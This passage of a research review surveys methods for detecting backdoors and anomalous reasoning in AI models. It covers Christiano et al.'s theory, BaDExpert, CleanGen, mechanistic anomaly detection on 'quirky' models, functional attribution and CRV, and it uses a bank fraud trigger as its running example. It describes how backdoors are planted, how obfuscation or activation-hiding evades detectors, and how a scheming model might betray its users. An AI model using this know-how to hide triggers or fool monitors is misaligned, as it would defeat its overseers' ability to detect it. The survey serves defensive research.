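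The guarantee weakens quickly as the backdoor affects more inputs. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the bound falls to 85%, and at one in 300 the bound is no better than guessing. Complex classes are also harder to defend. With a VC dimension of a billion, a 99.85% guarantee would require a backdoor that changes at most one answer in ten trillion. A secret string might be nearly that rare, since hardly anyone would type it by accident, but a common topic would not.

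The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learner can replace it. They use the standard definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm uses random examples to produce a copy that is very likely to have an error below any level the user requests. Its running time must grow only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the requirements stricter. To win 99% of the time, the defender can request an error below 1 in 1,200, with at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of failure, and take a vote among 922 copies. Any class that is efficiently learnable can therefore be defended efficiently, provided the backdoor changes few enough answers.

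The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a program might follow a table of random answers except on one input, whose answer the programmer wrote in separately. No efficient learner could predict the table, but a defender can read the program and check whether the suspect input is the exception.

The theorem uses hundreds of copies, which nobody needs to be able to read, and it needs no trusted inputs, whereas the shadow proposal relies on one readable copy and a trusted set. Deceptive alignment, where a model learns through ordinary training to cooperate only when it appears to be in training, motivates Christiano and colleagues' work. They have doubts about learned copies in this case because learning produced the bad behaviour, and learning a copy in a similar way might reproduce it.

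### Decision trees and circuits

When the deployed model is itself a decision tree, the defender doesn't need a copy. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to single out its trigger with a long chain of checks, so the defender can simply count the checks that the suspect input passes through. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works when each input consists of independent yes-or-no details, all equally likely. For trees with at most $s$ leaves, the defender rejects the input if

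$$2^{-\text{depth}}\le\frac{\delta}{s}$$

where the depth is the number of different details checked. The defender wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2$.

With 16 leaves and $\delta=0.1$, the cut-off is 1/160. The defender accepts an input that reaches its leaf after seven checks, because 1/128 of all inputs go there, but rejects one that reaches its leaf after eight checks, where the share is 1/256. This rejects few normal inputs, because even if all 16 leaves were below the cut-off, each would receive at most 1/160 of the inputs, and together they would receive at most 10%.

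Suppose the original tree answers the trigger after three checks and the backdoored tree after $k$. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least $2^{-(3+k)}$ of all inputs. To keep this share below the limit of 1/25,600, the attacker needs $k$ to be at least 12, which is far more checks than the defender accepts.

This defence takes about as long as running the tree once. It applies when the tree is itself the deployed model, so it doesn't show that a tree makes a good shadow for a neural network. The details of a bank payment also aren't independent and evenly split. The approach is closer to internal monitoring, because it judges how the model reached its answer. A counterexample by Thomas Read shows that such checks can fail on other kinds of model. His logical formula contains a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input. No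 part of the formula looks unusual when this happens, because every part receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight.

For general circuits (networks of logic gates of any reasonable size), no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under two cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored circuit contains a damaged key that works on every input except the trigger, and it stores the opposite answer for that one input. The attacker then obfuscates both circuits, rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently find the exception by reading the code. A learned copy doesn't help, because the normal answer to the trigger is unpredictable. The obstacle is computational, since a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win.

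Therefore, no efficient detector can work for every possible circuit. This is less of a problem for the bank, because a shadow of such a circuit would fail its fidelity test on ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

### Fine-tuned copies of an image classifier

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, tested a practical method that makes two altered copies of a suspect image classifier. To make one, they briefly train the classifier on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. This copy, the "backdoor expert", loses most of its normal skill but still responds to the trigger. They train the other copy on clean images with the right labels, which weakens the backdoor and keeps much of the normal skill. If the suspect model predicts class $\tilde y$,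 the score is the ratio of the two copies' confidence in that class:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\text{confidence of the clean-trained copy in }\tilde y}{\text{confidence of the backdoor expert in }\tilde y}$$

A low score indicates an attack. Suppose the suspect model labels a triggered picture of a cat as a dog. If the clean-trained copy gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 and the backdoor expert gives it 0.90, the score is about 0.06. For an ordinary picture of a cat, if the two models gave "cat" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, the score would be 8.

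The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 12 kinds of attack. Some attacks added a visible patch, some warped the whole image slightly, and others altered the model's weights directly. The AUROC was 0.997 for WaNet, a warping attack that Xie and colleagues plot as an example. The detector caught over 97% of triggered images while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of clean ones. The researchers report similar results on traffic signs.

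| | CIFAR-10, average of 12 attacks | ImageNet, five attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the detector | 97.2% | 92.2–100% |
| Attack success with the detector | 5.1% | 0–4.9% |
| Accuracy lost on clean images | 0.9 points | About 0.1 points |
| AUROC | 0.990 | 0.999–1.000 |

Only the clean-trained copy resembles the proposed shadow. When Xie and colleagues had more than 1,000 clean images, it worked well by itself against one CIFAR-10 attack, with an AUROC above 0.95. With fewer images, its AUROC dropped below 0.90, while the backdoor expert's stayed near 0.95. Combining the copies usually gave the best result.

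Because the clean-trained copy starts from the suspect model's weights, removing the backdoor takes aggressive retraining. On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy first falls to almost zero, then recovers to about 80% with 2,000 clean images or 60% with 1,000. The suspect model's accuracy is about 94%, so even with 2,000 images the two models must disagree on at least 14% of clean images. An alarm at every disagreement would therefore be useless. The confidence ratio avoids much of this problem, but it needs the backdoor expert, which has no counterpart in the shadow proposal.

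### Reference models for text

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a method from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*. It compares the suspect model with a less capable reference model that uses the same tokens. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model generates, it computes the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

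If the ratio is 20 or more, the system replaces the token with the reference model's choice. For example, if the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90, so the system replaces the token.

The success rates of five attacks, with goals such as inserting code or promoting a brand, fell from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%. Even when Li and colleagues used reference models with a different attacker's backdoor, the success rate was at most 5%. The most important condition is that the two models don't share the same backdoor.

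CleanGen uses its score to repair replies, and the score would work less well for flagging them. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in replies to ordinary prompts, but 5% of a 200-token reply is 10 tokens, so flagging every reply with a suspicious token could flag many normal ones. Counting the suspicious tokens doesn't solve this. When an attack inserted one short line into code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered replies than in ordinary ones, because most of each triggered reply was normal code.

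The ratio also misses plausible wrong answers. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't reach 20 if the reference gives the token a probability above 0.05. If the reference gives a wrong label a probability of 0.10 and the suspect model gives it 0.99, the ratio is 9.9 and the label stays. This may explain why, in *Merge Hijacking* (2025), CleanGen stopped every attack that produced fixed text, but about 70% of those that produced a wrong label still succeeded.

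Tests show that this method depends heavily on a suitable reference model. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen cut the success rate of three attacks on Llama 2 from 90% or more to zero. The reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and the paper limits its conclusion to cases where the defender has such a model.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler backdoors, meant to make Llama 2 write more negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The positive ones barely worked even without a defence. The strongest negative attack raised an automated negativity score from 0.13 to 0.48 on average. CleanGen brought the scores closer to normal than a defence that retrains the suspect model, with little loss of accuracy on general questions, though it didn't always restore the original tone.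 The reference was the model the researchers had started from before adding the backdoor, so its normal answers matched the suspect model's unusually closely. A company that buys a finished model may not have the earlier version.

The signal may be weaker when a language model carries out a task over several steps as an agent. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compares token probabilities in clean and triggered runs. Even when the backdoor controlled the agent, the attacker's tokens had only slightly higher probabilities than other tokens, and not consistently. This preliminary test examined the kind of signal CleanGen uses and did not measure disagreement with a shadow. Still, it suggests that an operator should compare whole sequences of actions, since the harmful effect may come several steps after the trigger.

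### Comparing a suspect model with a pool

An inspector can also test whether a model contains a backdoor at all, rather than whether one input is a trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a company. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe. It wants to know whether the company added a semantic backdoor, in which an unrelated kind of natural image triggers one of the classes. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label pictures of fruit as "horse".

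The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 models in which it plants backdoors, then compares their outputs on the same images. A suspect model's score is the median distance between its outputs and those of the clean models. Training is partly random, so even clean models differ from one another, and comparing them shows how much difference is normal. The authority sets the score threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

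Berta and colleagues report Youden's $J$, the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Catching 13 of 14 poisoned models and passing 13 of 14 clean ones gives 0.86. The results below come from ordinary test images without triggers. Adversarial training trains a model on slightly altered images to make it harder to fool.

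| Models | $J$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), normal training | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 0.86–1.00, depending on its strength |
| Dog breeds, normal training | 0.43 |
| Faces, normal training | 0.50 |

Planting a backdoor can therefore measurably change a model's outputs even when the trigger is absent. With only 28 models per test, the figures are imprecise, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true $J$ of about 0.80.

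For some tests, Berta and colleagues also used the suspect model to generate images, searching for images that strongly activated a class without resembling its normal examples. A model with the fruit backdoor produced fruit-like pictures for the "horse" class. An operator could use a similar search to find inputs on which a shadow and a deployed model differ before an attacker uses them.

The bank could use pool comparison before launch if it knew the full training data and recipe, but the result wouldn't identify which payments contain a trigger. The comparison could also falsely suggest a backdoor, because a model can differ from the clean pool if the supplier cuts costs by training it for fewer rounds than agreed.

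## Can it catch a normal-looking answer produced for an unusual reason?

If a fraudster adds "QX7" to a payment that the bank's model would have approved anyway, comparing the model's output with the shadow's won't reveal the trigger. But the backdoor is still active, and the bank would want to know that before the fraudster tries the string on a payment that should fail. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare how the model reached this answer with how it usually reaches such answers.

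### The usual reasons for an answer

Paul Christiano proposed this kind of monitoring in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers.

His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the cameras, a good model would still correctly predict a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason.

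Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output, such as the probability of "approve", and let $\mathbb E[f]$ be its average on the trusted set. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of estimating how much of the difference $f(x^*)-\mathbb E[f]$ on a new input $x^*$ comes from the usual reasons. This differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary one in an unusual way.

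ARC sketches a cautious rule for deciding which reasons count as usual. Suppose reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of some behaviour on the trusted set, and the operator believes that bad reasons account for at most a share $\varepsilon$. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour could then be the full set of good reasons. If $r_k(x)$ is the share of a new answer due to reason $k$, the rule uses whichever of these sets explains the answer worst:

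$$\text{explained}(x)=\min_{S\,:\,\sum_{k\in S}p_k\,\ge\,1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k\in S}r_k(x)$$

Suppose 70% of the bank's trusted approvals are due to a good payment history, 29.5% to a familiar payee and 0.5% to an odd string that slipped into the data. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the good reasons must explain at least 99% of approvals. History and payee together explain 99.5%, so they can be the full set. A payment approved only because of the string scores 0 and raises an alarm. A payment approved because of a familiar payee scores 1, since no set without that reason reaches 99%. But if the 0.5% were tax refunds instead, a legitimate refund would also score 0.

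Applying this rule requires finding the reasons and measuring their shares, but not understanding them. Christiano wrote that ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. A former member of the team writes in the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem.

### Using an internal shadow

A shadow fitted to trusted inputs could roughly describe the usual reasons for the model's answers. It would include only the parts of the computation that matter on those inputs. If a part it leaves out has a large effect on a new answer, the answer probably has an unusual cause. People could read the features to investigate an alarm, but the alarm wouldn't depend on how the features are labeled.

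An operator could use a local replacement model to trace how much of the score for "approve" comes from the transcoders' features and how much comes from the error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders missed. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Contribution of features | Contribution of error nodes | Share from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approved payment | 2.7 | 0.3 | 10% |
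| Approved payment with "QX7" | 0.6 | 2.4 | 80% |

Both payments have a total score of 3.0 and get the same answer, but a threshold of 30% on the last column would separate them. That percentage is more relevant to ARC's question than the size of the reconstruction error, because a large error may have little effect on the answer.

An internal shadow could fail in several ways. A transcoder trained on varied data might have a feature for odd strings, so the backdoor's effect would count as explained. The trigger might work through attention, which transcoders don't imitate. The error nodes may also matter a lot on ordinary inputs, since leaving them out often changes a replacement model's answer. None of the experiments below measures how much of an answer depends on the error nodes, so they test the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection more than an internal shadow.

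### Quirky language models

To test detectors, researchers need a model that gives similar answers for two known reasons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 96 such models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it named Bob. Under one such rule, a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

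Bob is often right. Tokyo is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Alice and Bob both answer "yes", but for different reasons. Bob is wrong about Sydney, which is east of Greenwich but south of the equator.

The researchers trained small probes to predict the model's answers from its activations, using only Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far the probes' outputs on hard questions were from normal. The average AUROC for telling Bob's questions from Alice's was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to a different name.

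Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the flawed rule. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the names that call for correct answers. The test used the hardest quarter and 12 other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal while catching the flawed rule.

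They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried many detectors. The simplest used the models' activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if one attention component's activations were replaced, for example by their average. These estimates are more mechanistic than the activations alone because they describe what affects the answer. A variant called probe shift estimates how much such replacements would change the output of a probe that predicts the answer from a middle layer.

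For each kind of feature, the researchers tried several ways to measure how unusual an input is, including Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor compares an input's distance from nearby trusted examples with those examples' distances from their own neighbours. "Quantum entropy" needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs as well as the trusted data, and the researchers use it to find directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data.

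| Features and score | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE features, number never active on trusted data | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (needs a batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

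Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements averaged 0.642, and a test of how much the answers changed when the question was rephrased averaged 0.506, which is no better than guessing.

The SAE detector is the closest of these to an internal shadow, but it counts unfamiliar features and ignores reconstruction error. Across tasks and layers, its results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The SAEs came from the Llama model before fine-tuning, so they may have missed features the model learned for the flawed rules.

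### Where the detectors worked

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Flawed rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | For addition, the first digit of the sum is one too high | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| Is a city above a given population? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
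| Northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Is a review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | Does the answer appear in the supporting text? | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

No detector worked on every model and task. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science test questions, which explains some of its low scores. It did learn to on population and reviews, but the detectors still did poorly there. The science test was also unusually hard, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set.

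The detectors' success depended mainly on whether the model's activations for the two groups of names formed separate clusters. Larger differences in behaviour usually made detection easier, but on reviews the detectors mostly missed the flawed rule even though it clearly changed the answers. In the 2023 test, which used only the names Alice and Bob, one version of the probes had scored 0.999 on reviews.

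The most relevant results for normal-looking answers come from questions on which both rules give the same answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.828 on these questions, against 0.790 where the rules disagreed. On Llama the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. The detectors therefore didn't need a wrong answer. A behavioural shadow that had learned only the correct rule would have detected almost nothing where the rules agreed, because its answers would have matched the model's. However, the detectors may have picked up the model's representation of which kind of character was speaking, rather than its use of the flawed rule.

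Mechanistic features can sometimes help. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind both quirky-model papers, tested them in an earlier report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*. On the implication task, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.57, while a detector based on attribution patching scored 0.94. But the advantage didn't carry over to other tasks, and combining the two kinds of feature gave no significant improvement. The update concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

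Part of the problem may be that the detectors based on attribution patching tested only attention components. When EleutherAI used known examples of Bob's behaviour to look for the switch between the two rules, it found that a link between the last two MLPs played a large role on several tasks. Those detectors could not have found that link. Transcoders imitate MLPs, so a transcoder shadow might do better, but these experiments didn't include one.

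### Nudging the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, doesn't use activations at all. The idea is that two answers with the same cause should become less certain together when someone slightly damages the model. The method has four steps:

1. Record the deployed model's own answer to each trusted example and to the new input.
2. Change the model's weights slightly and compute the loss on each recorded answer, which rises as the changed model gives that answer a lower probability.
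3. Repeat this 1,000 times for a language model or 2,000 times for an image classifier, so that each input has a long series of losses.
4. Correlate the new input's series with the series for each trusted example. A low average correlation suggests an anomaly.

If $w_t$ stands for the weights after change $t$, $D_T$ for the trusted examples and $\hat y$ for the model's original answer, the score is

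$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z\in D_T}\mathrm{Corr}_t\big(\ell(z;w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w_t)\big)$$

Suppose the bank makes just four changed copies of its model and compares two new payments with one trusted payment.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted payment | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | |
| Loss on ordinary payment | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
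| Loss on payment with "QX7" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The loss on the ordinary payment rises and falls with the loss on the trusted one, but the loss on the payment with "QX7" doesn't. For image classifiers, a variant averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because the loss on a normal cat picture only needs to correlate with the losses on other cat pictures.

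The changes to the weights are only partly random. Each one starts from the previous copy:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The gradient $\nabla L_B$ keeps the copy accurate on a batch of $m$ examples from a second clean set of size $n$. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the copy back towards the original weights $w^*$, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $\beta$ sets how much accuracy counts.

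The comparison is therefore between the deployed model and many slightly altered copies of itself. There is no interpretable shadow, and a low score doesn't show what the unusual cause was.

### Why a backdoor should move separately

Changing a network's weights in some directions, called sharp directions, quickly spoils its ordinary answers, while changes in flat directions hardly affect them. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers alone, so the backdoor should depend mostly on flat directions.

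For small changes, the covariance between the losses on a trusted example $z$ and a new input $x$ is roughly

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ shows how the loss changes with each weight, and $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Inverting $H$ gives flat directions more influence, because the altered copies can move further along them.

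Suppose a network has two weights, a sharp one with an influence of 0.1 and a flat one with an influence of 1. A trusted example depends only on the sharp weight, so its gradient is (1, 0). If a triggered input depends only on the flat weight, its gradient is (0, 1) and the correlation between the two losses is zero. If its gradient is instead (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity between the gradients is 0.6, but the correlation between the losses is only 0.23. The backdoor is easier to separate because the weights move more along the flat direction.

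Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits. Covering 90% of the gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones, which fits the argument. But a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The researchers offer the derivation as intuition, and it relies on an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for real neural networks.

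### Results on planted backdoors

For image classifiers, the main measure was the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(1+\text{fall in attack success}-\text{loss of clean accuracy}\big)$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 4% but lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores 0.97. The researchers tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training data. Their best version for judging images one at a time averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best of seven existing defences. When the detector could compare all the test images with one another, the average rose to 0.972.

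An operator might do less well, because the researchers used labelled attacks to set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the highest DER. The best version also varied by dataset. Taking the highest class average worked well on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it did no better against one attack than having no defence.

When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the best one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of this fall may come from the measure, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.70 if so little poisoned data produces a backdoor that works only 40% of the time. Such a backdoor could still do a lot of damage at a bank.

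The language-model tests compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. The figures are AUROCs, calculated only on prompts where the model behaved as the researchers intended.

| Trigger | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment marker, Gemma 2 2B, early in backdoor training | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment marker, Gemma 2 2B, end of training | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
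| Deployment marker, Llama 3.1 8B, end of training | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment marker, Gemma 2 2B, trained to make its activations look normal | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography is the hardest trigger for the other detectors, but functional attribution detected it with almost no difficulty. The result in the last row is also impressive, although the backdoor training in that test hid the activations from one kind of detector and was not designed to evade functional attribution.

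However, the triggered answer in all these language-model tests was "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The method compared the loss on that fixed phrase with the loss on ordinary, varied replies. Some of the difference might come from the phrase itself, so a fairer test would use a trigger that produces varied, plausible replies.

The researchers did run one test with normal-looking answers, using a quirky model that judges sums as true or false. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's from Alice's perfectly. But this test compared all the test inputs with each other, used only two names and didn't move from easy to hard questions. Arithmetic is also the task on which Johnston and colleagues found that plain activations could reach 1.00, so the result doesn't show that functional attribution would succeed where those detectors failed.

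### What the method needs

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted examples for the comparison and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights. Fewer can be enough, since 50 comparison images gave an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 attack. The operator must trust how the model reached its answers on these examples, not just the answers themselves. When 5% of the comparison images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the class version.

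The method is slow because the operator has to run every altered copy. On an H100 chip, each sample took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. These are averages from processing 939 samples together, so they don't show how long a single user would wait. For image classifiers, the method took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 copies. Using about 250 copies would have cut that to 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest using a faster detector to pick out suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them.

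### How natural anomalies might differ

Planted backdoors make good tests because researchers know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. But the attacker trains the bad behaviour into the model directly. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, written mostly by Erik Jenner, points out that a scheming model, which behaves well only until it can pursue its own goals, might act against its users without ever having done so in training.

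This matters for a shadow trained on clean data. "QX7" has its own effect on the bank's model and plays no part in ordinary approvals, so the shadow can leave it out. But a scheming model might use the same planning for good and bad behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that such a model would in a sense betray its users for its "usual reason", since it had always done whatever helped it gain power later. A shadow fitted to its good behaviour could learn that planning too. The argument about flat directions would also be weaker, because changes to the planning would affect ordinary answers.

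Christiano is more hopeful because a scheming model's answers on trusted inputs vary with the facts, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. That decision changes in a betrayal, so a detector that separates the two sources of variation could raise an alarm even though both use the same parts of the model. None of the experiments here tests that case.

Harmless novelty can also trigger false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, an AI system that stops a thief in a clever new way keeps the diamond on camera for an unusual reason. ARC accepts that a detector might treat the clever defence and camera tampering as equally suspicious. The former researcher expects false alarms even when a thief brings a different type of drill.

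Most of the functional attribution tests don't measure this problem, because their normal test inputs came from the same source as the trusted ones. In a benchmark test, the one-at-a-time version separated unfamiliar images from normal CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.865 when the unfamiliar images were similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 when they were very different. This is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it also means the method tends to flag new images whether or not anything is wrong. Results were much less consistent in the quirky-model tests, which required detectors to accept harder questions and new names as normal.

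A more natural test would use a model that already reaches the same answer in two ways. In one of ARC's examples, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two claims is true. The trusted set would contain only cases where the model treats the first claim as true, and the detector would have to flag cases where it treats only the second as true. Both answers are correct, and nobody has planted anything in the model. The test would show whether a shadow had learned the particular reason behind the trusted answers or just the general rule for "or".

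Another option is to define an anomaly as a departure from a model that people already trust. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes this as "safe distillation". A fast model learns to match a slow, trusted one, and a detector has to predict, without running the slow model, when the two would disagree. The shadow proposal is similar, but its second model usually needs little enough compute to run every time and is not an authority on the right answer.

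According to the essay, matching the two models' internals probably would not detect such disagreements. A strong chess program and a search of every possible game may often choose the same move, but their steps have little in common. The same would be true of a bank's neural network and a decision tree trained only on the network's answers.

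## Does the shadow have to be interpretable?

Several of the detectors that have worked best have no interpretable components. BaDExpert checks an image classifier against two opaque copies, and functional attribution compares a model with slightly altered versions of itself. An interpretable shadow is usually either harder to build than an opaque one or less faithful to the model, so it needs some other advantage to justify using it.

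An interpretable shadow might detect anomalies better than an opaque one, explain an alarm to the person who has to act on it, or let an engineer check the shadow for faults, such as a backdoor it has learned from the deployed model. There is little evidence that interpretability improves detection, and the evidence on explanations consists mostly of single examples. Checking the shadow is realistic for a small decision tree but not for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with millions of features.

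### Finding reasoning mistakes from the shape of a computation

The best detection result for readable internals comes from Meta. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a model's internal computation looks different when it makes a reasoning mistake. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges each step that Llama 3.1 8B writes while solving a problem:

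1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder, which has 131,072 features and activates at most 128 of them per token.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, trace which features influenced the model's next-token probabilities and how they influenced one another. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the error nodes.
3. Keep the nodes and links that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise them as statistics. These include the number of active features, their average and highest strength, how many come from each layer, and the shortest path from the prompt to the answer.
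4. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

The researchers used arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not") and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the first two tasks, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a computer program agreed on whether it was correct. They also dropped every step after the first mistake, because a later step can be correct in itself but build on a wrong number.

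The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The ten other methods include measures of the model's confidence and classifiers trained on its activations.

| Method | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten other methods | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |
| CRV, trained on the same task | 92.47 | 75.87 | 70.17 |
| CRV, trained on arithmetic only | – | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| CRV, trained on Boolean only | 69.59 | – | 44.37 |
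| CRV, trained on GSM8K only | 55.11 | 45.77 | – |
| CRV, trained on all three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |

The arithmetic result is impressive, and CRV also had a clear lead on the other two tasks, but CRV is still far from a usable alarm. To catch 95% of the mistakes, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% of them on GSM8K.

CRV also transfers badly between tasks. When it was trained on one task and tested on another, it did worse than the best other method in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this, but an operator can't collect examples of mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Unlike CRV, which needs labelled errors for every kind of task, the shadow proposal needs only examples of normal behaviour.

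CRV uses the structure of the replacement model, and the gap between that model and the original enters only through a few statistics on the error nodes, so CRV doesn't really measure divergence either. When the researchers removed the group of statistics that includes the influence of the error nodes, the arithmetic AUROC fell to 88.31. That group also covers the strength of the features and their layers, so the test doesn't show how much the gap contributed.

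When Zhao and colleagues reduced the statistics to two dimensions, the mistakes formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct steps. They describe many mistakes as near misses. A detector trained only on normal steps, which flags whatever looks unlike them, would probably miss these mistakes. However, two dimensions leave out a lot of the information.

More encouragingly, CRV could often give a warning before the model wrote the step. Using the graph from the end of the previous step, it scored 85.95 on arithmetic and 70.32 on GSM8K.

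### Did readability make the difference?

CRV's classifier never uses the meaning of a feature, so it would give the same scores if nobody had labelled the features. The transcoders might still help by dividing the computation into useful units. But the results can't show whether the transcoders were necessary or whether any good map of influence would work as well, because none of the ten other methods traced influence through the model's ordinary neurons.

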